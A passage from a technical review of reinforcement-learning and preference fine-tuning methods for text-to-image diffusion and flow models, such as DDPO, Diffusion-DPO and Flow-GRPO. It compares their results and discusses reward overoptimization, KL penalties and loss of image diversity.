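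The LLaVA experiment used prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike". The original generator never drew that scene successfully, so training on that prompt alone would have had no successes to reinforce. Its results on the prompt improved because it was learning from easier prompts at the same time. The changes also carried over to new animals and activities, such as a duck taking an exam. Nearly all the images became more cartoon-like, perhaps because LLaVA recognizes simple drawings more easily, or because pictures of animals doing such things are usually cartoons.

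DDPO also produced clear cases of overoptimization. When the reward favoured large files, the images eventually turned into noise. When prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write the number instead of drawing that many animals. One image had "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles. Black and colleagues handled this by using the last version of each generator before its images deteriorated. They left out a KL penalty, citing Gao and colleagues' suggestion that it may be equivalent to stopping early.

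### DPOK and the KL penalty

Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, developed a similar method at the same time but included the penalty. They could not calculate the KL divergence between the two generators' finished images, so they penalized the sum of the divergences at the individual steps, which they proved is at least as large. Both generators draw from Gaussians with the same σ, so the divergence at one step is

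‖fine-tuned mean − original mean‖² / (2σ²)

The penalty therefore grows when the fine-tuned generator, given the same noisy image, makes a different prediction from the original.

Fan and colleagues compared DPOK with supervised fine-tuning, using ImageReward as the reward. Supervised fine-tuning trained on 20,000 images from the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 and weighted each by its ImageReward score. DPOK also used 20,000 images but generated them during training. Both methods included a form of KL penalty. Fan and colleagues trained a separate LoRA for each of four prompts, which asked for a green rabbit, a cat with a dog, four wolves in a park, and a dog on the moon.

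DPOK reached higher ImageReward scores than supervised fine-tuning on all four prompts. Supervised fine-tuning also gave lower aesthetic scores, sometimes lower than the original generator's. Eight people compared sets of four images and on average preferred DPOK's for both prompt match and quality. This is probably because supervised training can only imitate the best images the original generator made, while DPOK keeps scoring new images as the generator changes.

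This is a narrow test, since each generator was trained and judged on the same single prompt. Fan and colleagues also trained on larger sets of prompts. The average ImageReward score rose from 0.22 to 0.55 on 104 MS-COCO captions and from 0.13 to 0.58 on 183 prompts from DrawBench, a set of test prompts for generators. Aesthetic scores rose by 0.04 on both. These runs needed 50,000 images and more tuning.

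The evidence that the penalty helps is weak. Fan and colleagues trained with and without it on the green rabbit prompt, and the model trained without it could produce oversaturated colours and unnatural shapes. But Black and colleagues ran DDPO without a penalty on the same four prompts, using one generator for all of them, and beat DPOK's published scores on ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor. The two teams used different training settings, including the learning rate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect. DDPO's aesthetic score for the four wolves also began to drop within 25,000 images, a sign of overoptimization that a penalty might have delayed.

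### Millions of prompts and three rewards

DDPO had trained on at most 398 prompts. In *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024), Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues at Pinterest and MIT used about 1.5 million prompts from DiffusionDB to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 2 on 128 A100 GPUs.

DDPO's running average for each prompt is impractical with millions of prompts, so Zhang and colleagues calculated each image's advantage by comparing it with the whole batch. Unlike DDPO's method, this can give a mediocre image a positive advantage when its prompt is easy. They also mixed in the generator's original training loss on 12 million LAION images with high aesthetic scores, instead of using a KL penalty. Without this loss, the images became grainy and less realistic.

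They used three rewards. ImageReward represented human preference. For prompts such as "an apple next to an avocado", the reward was an object detector's average confidence that the named objects were present. The third reward encouraged a balance of skin tones, which is a property of a group of images and not of any single one. The generator made 16 images for each prompt, a classifier sorted them into four skin-tone categories, and the reward was the negative of

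imbalance = √( sum over categories of (share of images − ¼)² )

The imbalance is 0 if each category has four images, 0.5 if the images split evenly between two categories, and 0.87 if they are all in one. Zhang and colleagues removed captions with ethnic or racial terms from the training prompts. On portraits of people in 100 occupations, training with this reward reduced the imbalance from 0.556 to 0.453, which is still far from even.

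They also trained one generator on all three rewards together:

| Rewards used to train Stable Diffusion 2 | ImageReward score | Object detection score | Skin-tone imbalance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 0.273 | 0.098 | 0.567 |
| ImageReward only | 0.783 | 0.114 | 0.659 |
| Object detection only | 0.304 | 0.226 | 0.575 |
| Skin-tone balance only | 0.093 | 0.076 | 0.479 |
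| All three | 0.701 | 0.182 | 0.499 |

Training on ImageReward alone made the skin tones less balanced, a loss of diversity that scores for individual images would not measure. Zhang and colleagues say that joint training achieves over 80% of the performance of the single-reward generators. Relative to the original generator, joint training kept 84% of the single-reward generators' gain in ImageReward, 66% in object detection and 77% in skin-tone balance.

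Human raters preferred the fine-tuned generator's images to those of Stable Diffusion 2 in 80.3% of comparisons. Their guidelines usually put image quality ahead of how well the image matched the prompt, much like the guidelines for ImageReward's raters.

### Are reward gradients easier to overoptimize?

Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 with several older methods, using ImageReward as the reward for each. Five people judged each comparison on 400 prompts.

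| Method | ImageReward score | Aesthetic score | Rank by human preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.845 | 5.918 | 1 |
| Weighting images by reward | 0.438 | 5.821 | 2 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.818 | 5.645 | 3 |
| ReFL | 1.290 | 5.845 | 4 |
| RAFT | 0.338 | 5.881 | 5 |

ReFL had by far the highest ImageReward score but ranked only fourth in human evaluation. Its images had excessive detail and fine-grained noise. Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that methods such as ReFL and DRaFT are more prone to overoptimization because they have direct access to the scorer's gradient. This is plausible, because that gradient can push the generator toward any pattern of pixels that raises the score, including patterns it would almost never produce by chance, while a policy gradient can only reinforce what the generator has already drawn.

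The experiment doesn't isolate that cause. ReFL's images had a much higher ImageReward score than the policy-gradient images, and a policy-gradient method might also produce bad images if it raised the score that much. The comparison with DRaFT-LV is less affected by this problem because the two scores are close, and people still preferred the policy-gradient images. But Zhang and colleagues trained DRaFT-LV as a LoRA, with a different learning rate and batch size, and without the original training loss. Their own method produced worse images when they removed that loss, so its absence could explain DRaFT-LV's lower rank.

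A fair test would give both kinds of method the same safeguards and compare human judgements at equal reward scores. Policy-gradient methods can overoptimize too, as DDPO did when it produced noise and pictures of turtles with misspelled text. The held-out aesthetic predictor would not have been a reliable substitute for human judgements, because it rated ReFL above DRaFT-LV while people ranked DRaFT-LV higher.

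The policy gradient also took longer to train, at 12.1 hours compared with 8.4 for DRaFT-LV and 6.9 for ReFL. It converged in about 1,000 steps, compared with 4,000 for DRaFT-LV, but each step used 2,048 images instead of 384.

### Diffusion-DPO

Preference data normally trains a scorer, which then trains the generator. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method developed for language models, combines the two stages. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes Diffusion-DPO, an adaptation of DPO to image generators by Wallace and others.

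The idea starts from fine-tuning with a KL penalty, where the ideal result multiplies each image's original probability by e^(score/β) and rescales. Rearranging that relationship gives a score for any image in terms of the two generators:

score = β × log(fine-tuned probability / original probability) + constant

The constant is the same for both images in a preference pair, so it cancels out in the Bradley–Terry model. Researchers can therefore put this expression into the usual loss and train the generator as if it were the scorer.

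Since the probability of a finished image is impractical to calculate, Diffusion-DPO uses denoising errors instead. Training adds noise to both images in a pair, and the fine-tuned and original generators each predict that noise. The calculation is then

gain = original generator's squared error − fine-tuned generator's squared error

loss = −log σ(k × (gain on preferred image − gain on rejected image))

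Here k is a positive number that combines β, the number of steps and a weight for the noise level. *Inversion-DPO* (2025) describes the loss as improving the denoising of preferred images more than that of rejected ones.

Training on preference pairs usually uses the second version of Pick-a-Pic and involves no image generation or scoring. Because the images are fixed, however, the generator gets no feedback on new mistakes it makes during training. Comparing two images still has an advantage over imitating good ones, because a pair can teach what makes one image better than the other even if the generator can already make better images than both. Most Pick-a-Pic images come from older generators, and *InPO* (2025) found that ordinary supervised fine-tuning on them made the newer SDXL worse, while Diffusion-DPO improved it.

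The method also assumes that a preference applies equally to every denoising step, which *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) calls a key limitation. If someone rejects an image for a badly drawn hand, the loss also penalizes the early steps that produced a good layout. *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model* (2023) makes the same assumption in D3PO, a related method that treats denoising steps as actions and applies DPO to them.

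### How much Diffusion-DPO improves images

Human studies of newer methods have included Diffusion-DPO as a baseline, and their results differ on how much it improves SDXL. In *Smoothed Preference Optimization via ReNoise Inversion for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025), six people chose among images from four versions of SDXL for 50 prompts. They picked Diffusion-DPO 22% of the time and the original SDXL 3%, and most of the remaining votes went to the paper's own method.

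*ToPO* (2026) suggests a much smaller gap. In a blind study with 16 people, its method won 66.0% of comparisons with the original SDXL and 63.3% of those with Diffusion-DPO. If the Bradley–Terry model held and there were no ties, people would prefer Diffusion-DPO to the original only about 53% of the time. The same calculation for Stable Diffusion 1.5 gives about 57%, based on *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024), whose method won 75% of comparisons with the original and 69% with Diffusion-DPO. These estimates are indirect and come from small studies by teams promoting competing methods, so they support the view that Diffusion-DPO helps but don't establish precisely how much.

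CLIP-style scorers remained important even though Diffusion-DPO doesn't train on them, because researchers used them to measure the results. In *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025), for example, a "win" means that a scorer, not a person, gave the image a higher score than the original generator's image. *Linear-DPO* (2026) reports these averages for SDXL on Pick-a-Pic prompts:

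| Scorer | Original SDXL | Diffusion-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore (× 100) | 22.29 | 22.71 |
| HPS v2 (× 100) | 28.05 | 28.68 |
| ImageReward | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 6.06 | 6.04 |

PickScore and Diffusion-DPO were both trained on choices made in the same app, so PickScore is not an independent check on Diffusion-DPO. HPS v2 and ImageReward were trained on judgments from paid annotators, so their agreement is better evidence of improvement.

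Diffusion-DPO can also damage images if training continues too long. Its loss depends only on the difference between the two gains, so the loss can fall while the generator gets worse at denoising both images, as long as it worsens more on the rejected one. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) observed this, and found that images became oversaturated or distorted as training went on.

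## The first studies of overoptimization, 2023 to 2024

Clark and colleagues found two problems with DRaFT training. With longer training on the aesthetic predictor, the animal pictures became near-copies of one high-scoring image. The generator trained on three scores added detail even to simple drawings. Several studies in 2024 tried to explain such failures, but they disagreed about whether better scorers would prevent them.

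### A held-out scorer and three remedies

Training with plain CLIP as the reward on the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes" raised the CLIP score, but the images got worse after many training steps. Training with a reward for images that are hard to compress eventually produced harsh textures and an octopus with more than eight arms.

To estimate overoptimization without human judges, Clark and colleagues trained generators on HPS v2 and scored the results with PickScore. If the HPS v2 score keeps rising while PickScore stalls or falls, the extra gain is probably specific to HPS v2. They tested three ways of limiting this:

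- **LoRA scaling:** after training, multiply the LoRA weights by a number below 1.
- **Early stopping:** use a version of the generator from earlier in the same training run.
- **KL penalty:** during training, penalize the squared difference between the noise predictions of the fine-tuned and original generators.

LoRA scaling worked best. It also takes less compute to tune, because one training run is enough to try any number of scales, while each strength of the KL penalty needs its own run. But this was a fairly weak test of the penalty, because Clark and colleagues calculated it only at the last denoising step, whereas DPOK adds it up over all the steps.

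PickScore is an imperfect measure here because, like HPS v2, it is a fine-tuned CLIP-H model and may have the same biases. It also scores each image separately, so its average can stay high even when all the images look alike.

Clark and colleagues tried two ways of restoring diversity, again with the aesthetic predictor as the reward. One was dropout, which switches off a random part of a network each time it runs. A dropout rate of 95% in the predictor did not prevent the collapse.

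They also added a reward for differences between images in the same training batch. Comparing every pair would have taken too much computation, so they paired the first image with the last, the second with the second-to-last, and so on. Their usual batch for such experiments had four images, so this gave only two pairs. They measured difference with Euclidean distance and with LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look to people. Neither gave satisfactory results. A large weight on LPIPS made the images more varied but lowered the aesthetic score and could make the images overly stylized.

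### TDPO-R

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, looked for the cause of overoptimization in the training algorithm. They suspected that methods such as DDPO overfit because they score only the finished image, not the partly denoised images that led to it. They also suspected primacy bias, the tendency of reinforcement learning systems to overfit to early training experience.

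Their method, TDPO, adds a critic, which is a small network that predicts the final score from a partly denoised image. The critic reuses the scorer's own encoder and adds five layers. Each denoising step then gets its own reward:

step reward = actual final score − score the critic predicted at that step

The reward is positive if the image turned out better than the critic predicted at that stage. TDPO also updates the generator separately for each denoising step, so it makes 100 updates per round of images, compared with two in the version of DDPO that the team ran.

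TDPO-R adds resets to reduce primacy bias. Every ten rounds, it gives new random weights to the critic's active neurons, which respond to at least some training images. Resetting the dormant neurons instead made overoptimization worse, and resetting all the neurons made it worse by a smaller amount. Zhang and colleagues conclude that dormant neurons restrain overoptimization while active ones carry the primacy bias. That explanation is speculative. Resetting active neurons also greatly increased the share of dormant ones, so the benefit might come from a weaker critic.

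The team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on one scorer and judged it with another. They paired the aesthetic predictor with ImageReward as judge, HPS v2 with PickScore as judge, and PickScore with HPS v2 as judge. In all three tests, TDPO and TDPO-R had better held-out scores than DDPO and AlignProp for a given training score. The advantage also appeared on prompts not used in training, including eight new animals. When the team trained on the aesthetic predictor, the resets worked better than a KL penalty.

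More frequent updates don't explain the improvement. When the team ran DDPO with 100 updates per round, it learned faster but overoptimized more.

Zhang and colleagues also compared images with nearly the same aesthetic score, about 7. AlignProp's images all had one painting style. DDPO made photographs with similar sunlight and grassy backgrounds, even for the prompts "shark" and "fish", while TDPO-R made both paintings and photographs. This suggests that what a generator loses depends on the training method as well as on how high the score goes. The evidence is limited to example images and automatic scores, with no human evaluation.

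TDPO had more mixed results in a later test by a different team. In *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the aesthetic predictor as the reward and measured diversity with LPIPS. They used TDPO without the resets.

| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Aesthetic score | Diversity (LPIPS) | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
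| Original | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| DDPO | 6.83 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| TDPO | 6.78 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| DRaFT | 7.22 | 0.46 | 0.19 |

TDPO had a higher ImageReward score than DDPO at almost the same aesthetic score, as in the original study, but its images were less varied. The ImageReward results are uncertain, with standard deviations of 0.47 for TDPO and 1.01 for DDPO. Lee and colleagues' new method searches for high-scoring images and trains the generator to imitate them. It reached an aesthetic score of 8.04 with a diversity of 0.53, so a higher score does not always mean less variety.

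### Faulty scorers or a faulty objective

Clark and colleagues saw the collapse of their generators as a sign of flaws in existing rewards. On this view, a fine-tuning method that quickly exposes a reward's flaws is useful because researchers can then fix them.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024) reported evidence for this view in *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models*. They generated 27,500 images with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and asked three annotators whether each one matched its prompt. They measured how often a scorer rated a matching image above a non-matching one for the same prompt. For counting prompts such as "three deer", ImageReward did so about 66% of the time and PickScore 73%, where guessing would give 50%.

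Kim and colleagues tried to improve the scorers by comparing each prompt with similar but incorrect ones. For "a photo of two dogs", the alternatives might include "a photo of three dogs" and "a photo of three cats". Their method, TextNorm, calculates

adjusted score = e^(s₀/τ) / (e^(s₀/τ) + sum of e^(sᵢ/τ) over the alternatives)

Here s₀ is the image's score with the real prompt, sᵢ is its score with an alternative, and τ is a constant. If vivid colours add the same amount to an image's score for every prompt, that amount cancels out. TextNorm raised the figure for counting prompts to 81% when applied to ImageReward and PickScore together.

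The team then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 30 of the prompts. With supervised fine-tuning, human judges preferred TextNorm's images for prompt match about twice as often as those from the plain scorers, and image quality was similar. With DDPO, prompt match improved more, but quality fell. Kim and colleagues suspect quality fell because they had tuned TextNorm on labels that mainly concerned prompt match. Correcting one weakness in a scorer may therefore still allow stronger training to make the images worse in other ways. The results may also somewhat overstate TextNorm's benefit, since the fine-tuning prompts came from the benchmark used to tune it.

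In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (September 2024), Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues rejected Clark and colleagues' explanation and argued that collapse results from maximizing the average score, however good the scorer is.

In their proof, the average score for a given prompt is the sum of each image's score multiplied by its probability. Moving probability from any lower-scoring image to the highest-scoring one raises this average, so a generator that maximizes it makes the highest-scoring image every time. If several images tie for the highest score, making only one of them gives the same average as making any mixture of them.

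The argument also explains why dropout failed. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the scorer, but each image still has one expected score when averaged over all the random choices. Dropout therefore replaces the original scorer with another fixed one, which has its own highest-scoring image.

The proof addresses only one part of the problem, the loss of diversity. Even with a scorer that agreed perfectly with human judgement, the generator would make one excellent image over and over. Images can get worse by human judgement while the score rises only if the scorer is wrong about something. *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control* had already separated the two problems in February 2024, noting that a loss of diversity matters even if the generator does not exploit errors in the scorer.

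The proof also assumes that the scorer rates each image separately. A score for a whole group of images can favour variety, as the Pinterest team's skin-tone reward does. Clark and colleagues were therefore partly right to blame the rewards, because a score for single images does not measure diversity, but making that score more accurate would not change this.

### How a KL penalty changes the optimum

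With a KL penalty, the best generator no longer makes a single image. The optimum is the reweighting described earlier, with p_ref(x) for the original probability of image x and r(x) for its score:

p(x) = p_ref(x) · e^(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation. At the optimum, moving a tiny amount of probability from one image to another must bring no gain. This means that r(x) − β log(p(x)/p_ref(x)) has the same value for every image, and solving for p(x) gives the formula. *Fine-tuning of diffusion models via stochastic control* (2024) treats the case of diffusion models rigorously.

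Suppose a generator makes two types of image equally often, and the scorer gives them 1.0 and 0.9. Their probabilities at the optimum have the ratio e^(0.1/β):

| β | Images scoring 1.0 (%) | Images scoring 0.9 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5 | 47.5 |
| 0.1 | 73.1 | 26.9 |
| 0.05 | 88.1 | 11.9 |
| 0.01 | 99.995 | 0.005 |

With β at 0.01, only about one image in 22,000 is of the second type. Yet under the Bradley–Terry model, a score difference of 0.1 means that 52.5% of people prefer the first type and 47.5% the second. The generator can therefore collapse almost completely onto one type even when people are nearly indifferent and the scores reflect their preferences accurately. With β at 1, it would produce the two types in the same proportions as people choose them.

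If photographs and drawings had equal scores, they would keep their original proportions at any β above zero. A generator that originally made nine photographs for every drawing would still do so. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves a similar result for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The penalty can preserve existing variety among options with equal scores, but it does not add any.

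The formula gives the same result whether the first type's 0.1-point lead reflects better images or an error in the scorer. If the lead is an error, nearly all of the output will be the worse type. Both explanations of overoptimization can therefore be true at once. Errors in the scorer can give the wrong images a slightly higher score, and a small β can then make those images dominate the output.

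Because training only approximates this optimum, a generator that stops early may be much more varied, and one that trains badly may be less varied. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* points out that policy-gradient methods estimate the KL penalty from the current generator's images. Once a type of image has almost disappeared, the generator rarely produces it, so training gets almost no signal to bring it back. A real generator could therefore collapse even at β = 0.1, where the ideal split is 73 to 27. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a small β can also push a language model towards a narrow set of high-reward outputs if the model cannot represent the ideal distribution.

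*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the KL penalty only opposes the pressure to collapse and needs careful tuning. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that rare outcomes count for more. Ideally, the model then produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards, about 53 to 47 in the example above.

### Annealed Importance Guidance

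Jena and colleagues found the KL penalty hard to tune. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the larger SDXL at eight penalty strengths, and each run took 32 hours of H100 GPU time. With PickScore as the reward, SDXL gave good images at a strength of 10, while Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at such strengths and did best at 0.1. A strength that works for one generator may therefore not work for another.

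LoRA scaling avoids the repeated training. Jena and colleagues showed that, under certain mathematical assumptions, it has the same effect as a penalty on how far the weights move from their original values. But both remedies constrain the generator throughout denoising, while preserving diversity mainly requires constraining the early steps, which largely set the composition.

Their alternative, Annealed Importance Guidance (AIG), needs no further training. At each step it combines the predictions of the two generators:

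combined prediction = γ × original prediction + (1 − γ) × fine-tuned prediction

The weight γ starts at 1 and falls to 0 by the last step. The original generator therefore produces varied compositions early on, and the fine-tuned one then refines them to score highly. Users can change how quickly γ falls without retraining, although steps that mix the two predictions require running both models.

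Jena and colleagues measured diversity by generating 50 images for each of 40 prompts and comparing their spread with that of the original generator's images. For generators trained on PickScore, AIG balanced score and diversity better than LoRA scaling or a KL penalty did. Its advantage was smaller for generators trained on HPS v2.

Neither LoRA scaling nor the KL penalty is clearly better in general. Clark and colleagues, who trained with HPS v2, found in favour of LoRA scaling. When Jena and colleagues compared the two, LoRA scaling tended to do better with PickScore as the training reward, but the KL penalty tended to do better with HPS v2. However, Clark and colleagues measured a held-out score, while Jena and colleagues measured diversity.

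In a user study with 36 people and more than 1,500 votes, participants compared sets of nine images made with AIG against sets made with unrestrained DRaFT. They favoured AIG for both diversity and quality, and it did not reduce how well the images matched their prompts. The study did not include simple LoRA scaling, so it doesn't show whether people would also prefer AIG to that method.

AIG relies on the assumption that a high-scoring image lies close to each composition the original generator starts. Jena and colleagues consider this reasonable for changes of style, but less reasonable for changes in the number or position of objects. If the early steps lay out three dogs instead of two, the later steps may be unable to remove one. In their experiments, AIG greatly improved image quality but did not significantly improve how well images matched their prompts.

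## Reinforcement learning on newer generators, from 2025

DDPO relies on a sampler that adds a little fresh noise at every step. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX are flow models, which normally add none, so the prompt and the starting noise determine the whole image. A policy-gradient method then has no usable step probabilities and no variation to learn from. In May 2025 two teams solved this problem by making the sampling random. Both trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which was developed for language models and compares several outputs for the same prompt. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) reports that research on this approach has grown rapidly since then and spread to video, speech and 3D models.

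### Flow-GRPO

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The ordinary sampler moves the noisy image a short way along the predicted velocity. Their version adds two terms:

x_next = x_now + Δt × (velocity + σ²/(2t) × predicted noise) + σ√|Δt| × fresh noise

Time t runs from 1 down to 0, so Δt is negative. The last term adds random noise, and σ controls how much. The σ² term compensates by removing more of the predicted noise. If the steps are small enough, the images at each stage have the same distribution as before, and with 40 steps the two samplers' images looked equally good. Each step now draws from a Gaussian distribution, so its probability has the same simple formula as in DDPO.

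Training then works much as in DDPO, with two main differences. Liu and colleagues add a KL penalty, and they calculate each image's advantage within a group of 24 images for the same prompt:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

The average comes from the group itself, so prompts don't have to repeat the way they do for DDPO's running average. This makes it practical to train on many prompts.

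Liu and colleagues made training more than four times faster by using only 10 denoising steps for the training images, compared with 40 for normal use. These images had blurred details and shifted colours, but the faults affected the whole group, so the scores still showed which images were better. Too little randomness slowed learning, and too much ruined the images.

One set of experiments used PickScore as the reward. The first column below gives the average on the test prompts, and the others give scores on DrawBench. DeQA measures visible distortions, and UnifiedReward is a general scorer. Both use vision-language models.

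| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | PickScore | Aesthetic predictor | DeQA | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.72 | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 3.33 |
| Trained without KL penalty | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 3.57 |
| Trained with KL penalty | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 3.66 |

Every score improved in both runs. Without the penalty, the images converged on one style, and different starting noises gave nearly identical pictures. With the penalty, the images stayed varied and PickScore was only 0.1 lower. Scores for single images don't measure diversity, and Liu and colleagues judged it from example images. They suggest that PickScore's overlap with their quality measures explains why quality did not drop without the penalty.

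### DanceGRPO and the added CLIP reward

In *DanceGRPO*, Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025) used HPS v2.1 as their main image reward. They made 12 images per prompt from the same starting noise, because using different noises in video generation had led to unstable training and overoptimization. They trained on more than 10,000 prompts, far more than DDPO used. When they tried DDPO's objective on flow models, training always diverged.

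On Stable Diffusion 1.4, DanceGRPO raised the HPS v2.1 score from 23.9 to 36.5. ReFL, an older method that uses reward gradients, reached 35.7. Unlike ReFL, DanceGRPO doesn't need a differentiable reward, and it also learned from a yes-or-no reward that recorded only whether an image scored above 28.

Training on HPS v2.1 alone gave images an unnatural, "oily" look, even for a prompt as simple as a photo of a cup. Xue and colleagues therefore added plain CLIP score as a second reward. The two scores have different scales, so the team calculated a separate advantage for each and added the two.

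| Generator and reward | HPS v2.1 | CLIP score | PickScore | GenEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX, original | 30.4 | 40.5 | 22.4 | 65.9 |
| FLUX, HPS v2.1 only | 37.2 | 37.6 | 23.0 | 56.1 |
| FLUX, both rewards | 34.3 | 42.7 | 22.8 | 68.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, original | 23.9 | 36.3 | 20.2 | 42.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, HPS v2.1 only | 36.5 | 38.0 | 21.7 | 52.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, both rewards | 33.5 | 39.5 | 21.5 | 52.2 |

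Training FLUX on HPS v2.1 alone lowered its GenEval score by almost ten points. Adding CLIP to the reward raised GenEval above its original level and kept 57% of the gain in HPS v2.1. PickScore did not reflect the drop and was highest for the run with the worst GenEval result. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, training on HPS v2.1 alone improved GenEval by ten points, and adding CLIP made almost no further difference. The older generator probably made so many real mistakes that raising its HPS v2.1 score also corrected some of them.

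In a human evaluation on 240 prompts, artists preferred the fine-tuned FLUX to the original. But Xue and colleagues show that after training, different starting noises tend to give similar images. The PickScore run without a KL penalty had the same loss of diversity.

### Whether the KL penalty only slows training

DanceGRPO leaves out the KL penalty because its developers saw little difference in performance without it. This fits Gao and colleagues' results for language models. Liu and colleagues disagree. When they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 directly on GenEval's automatic checks, the GenEval score rose from 63% to 95% with or without the penalty. But without it, DeQA fell from 4.07 to 2.77 and ImageReward from 0.87 to 0.44. With it, DeQA was 4.01 and ImageReward was 1.03, though training took longer.

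This is good evidence that the penalty can do more than delay the damage, but it is not conclusive, because GenEval scores can't rise much above 95% and a generator may keep changing after it gets there. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*. When their runs with and without a penalty had similar rewards, the images had similar faults, though they judged this by eye and did not measure it.

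The strength of the penalty could explain the disagreement. Liu and colleagues tuned theirs to keep the KL divergence small and nearly constant, whereas a weak penalty may let the generator drift just as far, but more slowly. They acknowledge that some prompts still produced overoptimized images.

In *Fine-tuning Flow Matching Generative Models with Intermediate Feedback*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3 on plain CLIP score with a related penalty on changes in the predicted velocity. The average HPS v2 score rose from 27.67 to 30.59 and ImageReward from 0.13 to 1.20, although neither was a training reward. Diversity, measured by the distances between the images' CLIP vectors, fell from 4.77 to 2.77. Without the penalty it fell to 2.49, so the penalty prevented only about an eighth of the loss.

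### How GRPO amplifies small score differences

Suppose a group of four images has PickScores of 21, 22, 22 and 23. The mean is 22 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. If the scores were instead 22.00, 22.01, 22.01 and 22.02, the differences and the standard deviation would both be 100 times smaller, so the advantages would be the same.

GRPO therefore updates the generator equally strongly in both cases. Yet under the Bradley–Terry model, people would choose the best image over the worst 88% of the time in the first group and 50.5% of the time in the second. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this an "illusory advantage" and blame it for overoptimization. They show that, for given differences from the mean, the training gradient is inversely proportional to the group's standard deviation, so GRPO enlarges differences more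 when the scores are closer together.

The main danger is a consistent bias, since random errors mostly cancel out over many groups. If a scorer gives slightly more saturated images an extra 0.01 points, this hardly matters when the images in a group differ greatly in quality, but it can determine the advantages when the images are nearly equal in quality.

Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1 Dev on HPS v2 with Flow-GRPO. Around step 160, the images became severely oversaturated while the HPS v2 score kept rising. With UnifiedReward, the images drifted more slowly toward an unnaturally dark style. HPS v2's scores span a narrower range within a group than UnifiedReward's, which fits the explanation, but the two scorers differ in many other ways.

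Their solution replaces scores with pairwise comparisons. A vision-language model called UnifiedReward-Think compares every pair of images in a group, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons it wins. They also tested a version that picked winners by ordinary UnifiedReward scores, which separates the effect of using win rates from the effect of changing the judge.

| FLUX.1 Dev | UniGenBench (%) | GenEval (%) | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic predictor |
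|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.3 | 62.9 | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPS v2 | 58.8 | 59.3 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| HPS v2 and CLIP | 61.8 | 64.9 | 22.61 | 1.30 | 6.25 |
| UnifiedReward, scores | 63.6 | 67.3 | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| UnifiedReward, win rates | 64.3 | 68.1 | 22.91 | 1.39 | 6.35 |
| Pref-GRPO | 69.5 | 70.5 | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

UniGenBench is the team's own benchmark of 600 prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro checks whether each image meets specific requirements. In a separate test, Gemini's answers matched the majority answer of five people 83% of the time.

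Pref-GRPO beat training on UnifiedReward scores by 5.8 points on UniGenBench. Only 0.7 of those points came from switching to win rates, and the rest came from using a model that compares images directly. Win rates noticeably reduced the dark style in the example images. The table also repeats DanceGRPO's finding that, on FLUX, training on HPS v2 alone lowers the GenEval score and adding CLIP raises it. All three held-out scorers rated the HPS v2 run above the original generator, so they would not have revealed the drop in GenEval.

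Win rates don't stop GRPO from amplifying small differences. If four images have a clear order, however close they are in quality, their win rates are 1, ⅔, ⅓ and 0, and their advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The benefit may instead come from limiting the effect of extreme scores. If one of eight images scores far above seven nearly equal ones, its advantage is about 2.6 when GRPO uses scores, but only 1.5 when it uses win rates from a full ranking, so an image that exploits the scorer unusually well has less influence. Keeping the scores but not dividing by the standard deviation would test the original explanation more directly.

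Comparing pairs takes longer because a group of 8 images has 28 pairs and a group of 16 has 120. In Wang and colleagues' timing test, it increased the reward calculation time for each training step from 3 to 7 seconds with groups of 8, and from 5 to 22 seconds with groups of 16.

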